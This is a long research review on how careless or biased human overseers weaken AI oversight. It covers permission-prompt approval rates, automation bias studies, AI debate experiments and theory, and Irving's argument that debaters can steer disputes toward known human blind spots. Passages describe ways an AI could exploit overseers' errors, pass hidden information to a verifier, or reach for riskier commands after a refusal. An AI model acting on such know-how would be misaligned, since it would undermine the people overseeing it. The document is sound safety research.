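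In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) applied an extended version of the tool to an AI receptionist designed for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. A visitor scans a booking code at a kiosk, clicks an emailed link, and receives an access code for the building. Quamara and Viganò added a fourth mutation, in which the visitor confuses the order of the steps.

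Several mistakes break the security goals without any attacker. A visitor who scans the booking code again instead of clicking the link gets another link, because the kiosk accepts the second scan as a valid step. A visitor with two bookings may scan both codes and receive two links, each of which the kiosk would accept. Someone who clicks the link for a different booking may get an access code that doesn't work, or get in on the wrong booking if the system fails to check.

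These findings are best read as a list of things to test. The tool assumes that the kiosk responds to each mistake, but the real one may refuse, so Quamara and Viganò recommend checking any attack with the designers. Their account of skipped steps is also inconsistent. They say that skipping doesn't violate the goals because it leaves the procedure incomplete, but their summary of results shows violated goals in five of the eight variants.

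The study is also less relevant to AI oversight than its setting suggests. The kiosk has a language-model chatbot, but the formal analysis treats the kiosk as a fixed program. The formal model also leaves out the person most like an overseer, the employee who invited the visitor and has to consent to the visit.

Adjusting the other participants is still useful for AI agents, which do respond to human mistakes. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses permission. If a developer refuses a harmless command by mistake, the agent may try something riskier, so an analysis that ends with her refusal misses part of the damage. Her surroundings matter too. *Nothing is Out-of-Band* (2024) offers a more general framework. As Quamara and Viganò describe it, other ceremonies run in parallel and affect how a person behaves. This could describe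 a developer who approves commands during a meeting, though they call the framework's treatment of distraction preliminary.

### The careful reviewer who is wrong

Now suppose the prompt lists every branch by name and states that they are on the shared server. The developer reads the whole list. She remembers the team abandoned one branch in the spring, decides it can be deleted, and approves the command. But a colleague started working on that branch again last week.

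The customer didn't skip a step or break a rule, and a verification code would have made no difference. Basin and colleagues exclude her case by assuming that a customer's note reflects what she wants, that she won't misinterpret it, and that she always compares two payments correctly.

As with the semi-honest class, her mistake would be a deviation if the rule were worded differently, for example as "approve only harmless commands". But the infallible human would then always have to know which commands are harmless, and a security proof for that person wouldn't apply to any real reviewer. The untrained human also covers her, but only because, like the malicious class, it covers everybody.

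The designer needs to know how often the overseer is wrong and about which commands. Sets of traces record only whether a mistake is possible, not how likely it is. To model errors of judgement, the designer needs the oracle models used in the theory of debate, in which the human's answers can be wrong with some probability or on some share of the questions.

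## How careless human overseers are: what the measurements show

Any theory of fallible overseers must assume an error rate, and researchers have recently measured how often reviewers, people who judge AI systems' answers, and raters are wrong. A designer also needs to know whether overseers make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each overlook a different tenth of the dangerous commands, the other nine can catch what one misses, but if all ten overlook the same tenth, adding more reviewers like them doesn't help.

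### Why approval rates prove little

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, where people who see too many prompts stop reading them. That may well be right, but the approval rate also depends on how many of the commands are harmless.

Let d be the share of commands that are dangerous, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless commands she refuses anyway, perhaps because she has changed her mind. Her refusal rate is then

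r = d·c + (1 − d)·f.

The published figures give r, which fell from 7% to 3%, but the safety of the shared branches depends on c. If one command in 200 is dangerous, r is only half a percentage point higher for a reviewer who catches every dangerous command than for one who catches none, and a small difference in f would hide that gap. The fall in r could mean that users became less attentive or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

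Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. But users mostly judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, and they may reject one only because they prefer another approach. The 39% therefore suggests that users pay attention, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used this setting or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involve automatic approval. Users who choose this knowingly accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

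### Planted commands

To measure c, somebody has to plant commands whose danger is beyond doubt. Anthropic did this in the study with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of them. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. The classifier judged the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
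| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't give the 137 and the 110, but they follow from the other numbers by subtraction. They show how well a person would back up the classifier. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. If testers and the classifier failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, probably because some commands looked more harmless than others to both.

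The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but not necessarily all of it. Each tester met only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. In a test Anthropic ran in March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A developer who has just asked for a clean-up could easily make the same mistake about her own request.

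Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two settings, so their tasks may have differed. Anthropic was also defending a decision about its own product.

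### Ordinary users and plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study without corporate funding, tested people from outside the software industry. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused every action of an AI assistant over a simulated day, using prompts that described each action in plain language. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions. Participants stopped 60% of the unauthorised actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones.

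That is far better than 13.6%, but the task was easier. There were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them deserved a refusal, and "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easier to understand than a shell command. Unauthorised actions can also be welcome. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but many travellers might appreciate. Excluding the phone call, participants let through 32% of the unauthorised actions instead of 40%.

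Between 7 and 12 people approved each of the other six actions. These totals are consistent with either a dozen people who approve almost everything or 34 people who each lapse about a third of the time. The difference matters to an employer because asking the same person twice may help if she lapses only now and then, but is useless if she approves everything.

In another group, a model screened the actions first and passed on only ten of the 18, including all seven unauthorised ones. Participants still approved the unauthorised actions 46% of the time. Seeing a shorter list of more suspicious requests didn't make them noticeably stricter, although they may not have realised that the list had changed in this way.

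Developers describe themselves as more careful than these results suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read carefully and understood what they read, they would have caught nearly half of the planted commands. Developers may overrate their own care, or paid testers may be less careful than developers. Reading a command may also often not be enough to see the danger.

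### Checking an answer that is usually right

A person who checks an AI's answer has often seen the answer already and knows that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied two tendencies this encourages. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

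In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual questions, and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Those who sent none did best. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

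With this strategy, the pair can score higher than either partner alone without any checking. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. Together they score 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. Once the model knows everything she knows, the advantage disappears. The message counts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. But the pattern was absent from another task in Bowman's experiment, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, and so could hardly have known the answers themselves.

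Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The model got three of the four questions right, so copying its answers would have scored 75%. Participants scored 69%. Those who had first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from 75%.

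Participants did much worse when the model was wrong than when it was right, which the averages don't show. In a longer version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that participants were right on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model was wrong (38%). Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. So they had some ability to detect its mistakes, but they repeated most of them. Arguments for both answers helped on the questions the model got wrong, although they didn't significantly improve the overall score.

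Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and it made no difference. But the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 answered similar questions better when it imitated the participant's way of questioning it, and nobody earned it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would do better if they were paid for correct answers.

In their main experiment, people had far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours each in total. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question before they started and knew that its answers were right most of the time. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, and copying GPT-4 would again have scored 75%.

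After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One found nothing that "specifically disputed" the answer and concluded that it must be correct. This is partly reasonable, since finding no objection is some evidence for an answer from a usually reliable source. But many of these searches had little chance of turning up an objection. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

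The participants did 16 hours of research, so laziness is a poor explanation for their results. They were laypeople and the models are now old, so the exact scores won't carry over to an expert with a current model. The expert would recognise more mistakes, but the better model would make fewer, which would give her less reason to look for them.

### Experts and the agent's preferences

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether an agricultural cooperative should expand an advisory programme. The specialists had to choose between two defensible methods at each of four points, and a coin toss determined which one the agent would argue for. They chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

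When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect this large probably doesn't depend on the details of the analysis.

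Either method was defensible, so the experts made no errors in the usual sense. The result is still awkward for protocols that treat the human as an oracle, whose answer defines what is correct. If she usually adopts whatever the AI favours, the AI helps set the standard for its own work.

### Judges of a debate

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Michael et al. and Khan et al. found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Kenton et al. found no consistent benefit when the debaters lacked this advantage.

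Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Each participant picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words.

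Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, participants could question a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The improvement in the debate group is statistically significant, but it partly reflects a low starting point. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, and as a group they initially did worse than chance. If the debate had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right afterwards, and 92 coin tosses produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The comparison group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

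Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after it). Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A designer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to other judges, but confidence can be misplaced, as it was for the freelancers who became surer of GPT-4's mistakes.

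The title simplifies the results for AI judges, which were mixed. After the debate, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance. Many of the facts were probably in both models' training data, and both models were more accurate before the debate than the human judges were after it.

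Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the experiment measures average performance. A debater that could choose its claims to exploit the judges' weaknesses might do more damage.

### Raters who get help from an AI

A rater can let an AI do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers about crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

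The 44% is the share of researchers who had noticed AI use, not the share of workers who used it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%, so less experienced colleagues may have missed it. Most relied on clues such as a typical AI style or an implausibly fast answer. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers used AI to write text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they used it for open-ended questions.

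All these figures concern written answers. A rater who only has to click on the better of two replies has less to gain from using an AI, unless the replies are long. Still, AI-written answers can end up in training data. Of the 100 experienced researchers, 38 had used crowdsourced answers to train machine learning models. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, six had kept AI-written answers in their data without special treatment.

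Some organisers show raters an AI's suggestions, hoping to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 labels for subjective questions. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but the workers felt more confident and adopted many of the AI's labels. Since they saved no time, they probably weren't just clicking to get finished.

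The researchers then tested an AI model against these labels. For some labels, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.56 higher than when they used labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The model itself was no better, and its scores rose because the raters had moved closer to the AI's answers.

The usual check on raters is to have several of them label the same items and measure their agreement. Since people also agree by luck, researchers often report

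κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Yan had three people label 120 software tools by the kind of data they handle and by whether they affect anyone besides the user, and κ was 0.89. That is high, but the task had clear definitions. Recent figures are hard to find for the labels that shape chatbots most directly, where a rater picks the better of two replies.

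Agreement is also a poor measure of care when raters use AI. If they all copy the same model's answers, κ is 1, and an organiser who looks only at κ will conclude that they are excellent raters.

### Random slips, shared biases and withheld effort

A random slip is an unpredictable mistake that doesn't depend on other people's mistakes. The clearest examples come from the experiment with 192 people, where in four cases the participant seems to have chosen the opposite of what she meant (Recchia and colleagues count these among the 72 right answers). Slips weaken both completeness and soundness, but repetition can correct for them if each answer is right more often than not.

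If three people each make a mistake independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.2 this is about 0.10, so voting halves the error rate. For p = 0.864, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers approved, it is 0.95, so voting raises the error rate. Blocking a command if anyone refuses it would work better, but ten independent testers would still all approve 23% of the dangerous commands, and they would probably hold up many harmless ones.

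Shared biases lead people to make the same mistakes on the same questions, as with the participants who followed GPT-3.5 into its errors and the judges who did worse than a coin toss before the debate began. Voting doesn't help against such errors. If each person is right 38% of the time when the model is wrong, a majority of three will be right only about 32% of the time. Shared biases mainly threaten soundness, because an AI that can predict them could steer a debate towards the questions that people get wrong.

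An overseer withholds effort when they could do the work but don't, like a developer who switches off the prompts or a crowdworker who pastes in a chatbot's answer. This undermines any guarantee that assumes a human judgement, since there may not be one. In the worst case, the AI being checked answers the protocol's questions about itself. However, effort may respond to incentives, and a high enough chance of being caught might deter people from withholding it.

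It is often unclear which of these a study has measured. The tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 prompts may be too tired to take it in, or she may have decided that reading isn't worth the trouble. An experimenter could learn more by paying some participants for correct answers and by repeating questions later, since people are unlikely to make the same slip twice. Errors that persist despite both measures are probably biases.

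A drop in attention after 50 prompts is predictable, whatever its cause. A proof that treats human errors as random therefore wouldn't cover an attacker who waits until after the 50th prompt.

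## Debate when human errors are random and independent

In the simplest model, a careless overseer answers wrongly with a fixed probability, regardless of the question or anyone else's answers. Few real overseers are like this, but the model gives an idea of what a protocol can achieve in favourable conditions.

### Majority votes

Suppose five people each get 10% of the questions wrong. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

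10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 0.86%. If all five make the same mistakes on the same questions, the rate stays at 10%. In an intermediate case, one question in twenty misleads everybody and random slips account for the rest of each person's errors. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring this below 5%.

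Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right if the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent, since people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Condorcet's argument might still work within a group of questions that share such a cause, because the remaining errors could be independent, but it fails if the shared evidence misleads most people.

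He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured the effect among medical novices deciding whether lung scans showed cancer. Without AI assistance, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majorities of three 70.5%. If errors had been independent, the majorities would have been right 75.6% of the time, so voting produced about a third of the expected improvement.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent voters. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

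n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In the example where one question in twenty misleads everybody, φ is about 0.47, and the five voters are worth 1.7 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to language questions and found that nine AI models were worth about two independent judges, and ten people between 4.0 and 5.8. The figures for people are probably too high, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as a mistake.

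### Judging a single step

Voting also multiplies the work. If an AI's task involves 1,000 human judgements, five votes on each require 5,000 answers, and about nine of the verdicts will still be wrong. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, people judge only one step of the task. "Doubly efficient" means that the verifier does little work and that an honest debater doesn't need much more computation than the task itself requires. In the original theory of debate, the honest debater could need exponentially many steps.

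In one example, a researcher asks an AI whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The AI must follow a written procedure: search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. In the theory, the procedure is a program M that can ask a human oracle O questions, such as whether a particular study has a clear flaw. A transcript records the result of each of the program's T steps.

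The simple version of the protocol assumes that the same question always gets the same answer:

1. Debater A writes out the whole transcript, including the conclusion.
2. Debater B points to one step that it considers wrong, and to the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only these entries and checks the step, asking a person if it requires a judgement. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

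If the conclusion is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries before it, and B can find that step by carrying out the procedure itself. If every step is correct, B can't point to one that would fail the check. People answer at most one question, no matter how many studies the review covers.

This is an example of debate with cross-examination. The verifier can read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it, and all three participants may question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other. The copies have to give consistent answers, which may make it harder to lie. With language models, creating a copy only requires running the model again or removing earlier messages from its context.

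Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination. A states what the program's memory contains halfway through, B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. But the verifier has to check a complete record of the memory in every round, which can require a lot of reading.

The theorem for the simple version assumes that people make no errors, but the effect of the simplest careless overseer is easy to calculate. Suppose that the debaters argue about what a careful person would say, and that the person who judges the disputed step is wrong 10% of the time. The probability that a false claim survives is then at most 10%, as is the probability that a true claim fails, however long the transcript is. If five independent people vote on the disputed step, both limits fall to 0.86%, and this requires five answers instead of 5,000.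 The calculation relies on every question having the same error rate, because B chooses which one people see.

### The protocol for random answers

Careful people can disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each human answer as random in their main result, Theorem 6.2. Question z gets the answer "yes", written O(z) = 1, with some probability. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) spell out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the answers are independent even when a question is repeated. A single rater would remember her first answer, so it makes more sense to imagine a new person from a large pool each time. The probability is then the share of the pool who would say yes.

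Since the program depends on random answers, its conclusion is random too. The theorem covers programs that reach the conclusion "yes" with a probability above 2/3 when yes is correct, and below 1/3 when it isn't. A claims that the probability is at least 2/3, and B disputes this. They go through the program step by step:

1. A states a probability p̂ that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
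2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole number from the sum.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the next entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B can stop the debate if it thinks that A has broken the rules, for instance by misstating p̂.
5. If B stops the debate, the verifier collects r human answers to the question at this step. A loses if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by at least 1/(4d), where d is a constant, and otherwise wins.
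6. If B never stops the debate, A wins if the final entry is 1 and loses if it is 0.

Suppose A estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one of the caffeine studies. The debaters supply 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. Since this is below 0.75, the transcript records a flaw and A excludes the study. If B thinks that only half of people would find a flaw, it stops the debate and the question goes to human raters.

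Neither debater can rig the draw, because the result is uniformly random as long as one number is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it. The protocol keeps the numbers independent by getting them from separate copies of the debaters, neither of which sees the other's choice. If B never objects, the debate is in effect a simulated literature review in which the AI systems predict the human answers and no human needs to be consulted.

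By Theorem 6.2, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 if the claim is true, and a dishonest A wins with probability at most 2/5 if it is false. Both bounds hold however much computing power the dishonest side has. The margin is narrow, but a majority verdict over about 130 independent debates reduces both error rates to about 1%.

The protocol applies only to tasks that people could check in full, step by step, if they had enough time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this class of problems as limited, and later protocols are designed to go beyond it.

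### The Lipschitz condition

The verifier can't detect very small misstatements, because a sample of human answers only approximates the true share. A could therefore misstate every estimate slightly, and over thousands of steps these errors might change the conclusion. To rule this out, the theorem requires that small changes in the human answers have only a limited effect on the program's conclusion.

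A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

maxₓ |P[M with O accepts x] − P[M with O′ accepts x]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

The right-hand side is K times the largest difference between the two oracles on any question. On every input x, the probability that the program accepts must change by less than this when one oracle is replaced by the other. Strictly speaking, each maximum is a supremum.

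K depends on how the program combines the answers, and on what the answers are. The following values, which are approximate, are for a program that can ask 1,001 separate questions:

| How the program reaches its conclusion | Share of people who say yes to each question | K |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one question at random and adopts the answer | Any | 1 |
| Follows the majority of the answers | 90% | 2.3 |
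| Follows the majority of the answers | 51% | 24 |
| Accepts only if every answer is yes | 100% | 1,001 |

The contract in which every clause must be right belongs in the last row. If people wrongly reject one sound clause in a hundred, a contract with 1,001 sound clauses will almost certainly fail. The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K², so debate saves work on long tasks only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

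Even when the condition holds, A can still vary its estimates within the verifier's tolerance. Holland and colleagues show that A could use this to send the verifier information unrelated to the claim and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing A's estimates with human answers over several rounds to reveal whether A persistently skews them.

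### What happens when the answers are careless

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition to limit what a dishonest debater can do, but it also limits the effect of carelessness. If the probability of a yes differs by at most η between attentive and careless people on every question, the probability that the program accepts differs by less than Kη, where K is the Lipschitz constant. For K = 2 and η = 0.05, that is less than 0.10.

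Suppose attentive people would lead the program to accept a claim with probability 0.80. With careless people, the probability is still above 0.70, so it meets the theorem's threshold of 2/3 and the debate favours the right side. But if the probability with attentive people is only 0.70, careless people could lower it to almost 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

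A rater who tosses a coin instead of reading one question in ten has an η of at most 0.05. If she always answers yes to the questions she doesn't read, η can be as high as 0.10. Testers in Anthropic's study did much worse, approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Careful people would presumably have refused nearly all of them, so η would be close to 0.86. With K = 2, the bound then exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee a low η, because η is the largest difference on any single question.

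A more basic limit is that the theorem verifies the conclusion the program would reach with the answers people actually give, including careless ones, so it does not correct for carelessness.

Suppose 95% of attentive readers would notice a flaw in one of the caffeine studies, but only 70% of the raters do, because the evidence is in a footnote. If A writes 0.95 and B objects, the verifier finds that about 70% of the raters agree, and A loses, since with K = 1 the verifier tolerates a difference of only 1/600. A has to predict the raters' careless answer to win, and training by this protocol would teach it to do so. Asking more raters of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely.

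Shared errors also fit the model. If a question misleads 90% of people, the oracle gives the wrong answer with probability 0.9, and the theorem takes this probability as correct. The independence assumption is therefore weaker than Condorcet's. Answers to a given question must be independent of each other, but the error rate may vary from question to question. Raters who confer, or who all copy the same chatbot, would still violate this assumption.

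A designer can remove some of the carelessness by changing the program. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If the program asks five people about each study, the debaters simulate all five votes, and real people still answer only the one question in dispute. With five votes, the chance that the program detects the flaw in the footnote rises from 70% to 84%. A majority vote helps only on questions that most people get right.

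### Twenty million answers

The number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192d² log 100, where log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, this gives d = 150 and

r = 192 · 150² · 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

At a minute per answer, settling one disputed step would take over 330,000 hours of work. For K = 2, it would take four times as many answers. The proof requires this many because the sampled share must be within 1/1,200 of the true share with 98% probability, whereas an opinion poll of 1,000 people is accurate to about three percentage points.

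The constants are not optimised. The proof shows that an honest A wins with probability above 0.63, although the theorem states only 0.60. Replacing the proof's statistical inequality with a sharper standard one, Hoeffding's, reduces the 19.9 million to 3.3 million with no other changes.

Far fewer answers seem to be needed if both debaters know exactly how people would answer. If K = 1 and B objects only to estimates that are off by more than 0.1, about 740 answers are enough to judge an objection with an error rate of at most 5%. By a rough calculation, A would then win at least 63% of debates over true claims and at most 48% of debates over false ones. Asking over 700 people about one question is still a lot, but an organisation could do this occasionally.

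Debate requires a judge to read as well as humans to give answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures human effort by the number of transcript entries a judge must look up, and concludes that this number can be very small even for complex tasks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem a little stronger. It also measures work only by the number of questions to the oracle. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the paper "just a baby step".

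The demands on the AI systems may be harder to relax than the constants. In the proof for K = 1, an honest A estimates the share of people who would say yes to within 1/1,200 at every step. A can do this because the model gives the debaters their own access to the oracle, which represents what they learned about human judgement in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. Chen and colleagues also doubt that the two debaters will be equally capable or that one of them will be truthful.

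### An oracle that is sometimes wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that allowing random answers only partially addresses the problem of human error, and ask whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some subset of the questions incorrectly.

They suggest two versions of the problem. In one, the oracle makes arbitrary errors on a randomly selected subset of questions. In the other, the subset is limited only in size, so it might consist of exactly the questions on which a particular conclusion depends. The second version is closer to the case of the footnote that most raters overlook. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since described systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

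## Errors in unknown places and an AI that chooses the questions

People who answer 99% of questions correctly can still misjudge every debate if the debaters steer each dispute to a question from the other 1%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes this problem and sketches a protocol that might reduce it.

Irving models human judgement as an oracle

H: X → ΔY,

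which assigns to each question in a set X a probability distribution over the answers in a set Y. Irving's assumption about people's accuracy, Claim G, is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Nobody knows which questions people get wrong. If a designer does know, Irving hopes that other methods can deal with the errors.

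Theories of debate usually assume more than this. They start from a computation M that is too large to run in full, and assume that its result would be safe if people answered all its queries. M receives only the answers, so it would have to average out random errors by querying often enough, and get around systematic errors by using different queries. Irving considers this "a lot to ask of M" and looks for a protocol that adds the missing protection whenever Claim G holds.

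### From 1% to 100%

The argument that a small error rate can become a large one has five steps:

1. People answer only a small share of natural questions wrongly.
2. Training rewards a debater for winning, whether or not its claim is true.
3. Some false claims can win if the dispute comes down to a question that people get wrong.
4. Training therefore pushes debaters towards such questions.
5. So people may be wrong far more often in debates than elsewhere.

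Suppose there are a million natural questions, all equally common, and people get 10,000 of them wrong. An organiser who checks 500 at random will find about five errors and report that people are 99% accurate. If a trained debater then makes every dispute depend on one of the 10,000, people are wrong every time, although their competence has not changed.

Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that debates between trained debaters lead to. If the error rate on the natural distribution is ε, and no question is more than c times as common in debates as it is naturally, then the error rate in debates is at most cε. In the example, ε is 1% and c is 100, so the bound is 100%. If a debater could make questions at most five times as common, the error rate would be at most 5%.

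A dishonest debater can win by choosing among existing questions, without inventing any. Suppose a correct transcript in the simple version of doubly-efficient debate contains 1,000 human judgements. If people misjudge 1% of such steps, scattered at random, the transcript almost certainly contains at least one misjudged step (probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%). Debater B can point to that step and defeat a true claim. The Lipschitz condition doesn't help much, because its limit on the damage depends on the largest error on any single question, and here some questions mislead everybody.

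The third step of the argument is the least certain. A false claim may have no supporting argument that depends only on questions people get wrong, or the debater may fail to find one. But many human errors are predictable. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, for example, participants mostly repeated the AI's mistakes.

### Simulated overseers in a word game

An experiment based on the party game Codenames shows on a small scale how training can exploit an overseer's blind spots. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. A language model, Llama 2, gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

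During training, the model's reward depended on an overseer's verdict. The overseer was a short program, so the researchers could choose its flaws. A lazy overseer skipped two of the good words and tended to underestimate clues. A negligent overseer skipped two of the bad words and tended to overestimate them. A biased overseer looked at every word but treated two of the bad ones as half as similar to the clue as they were.

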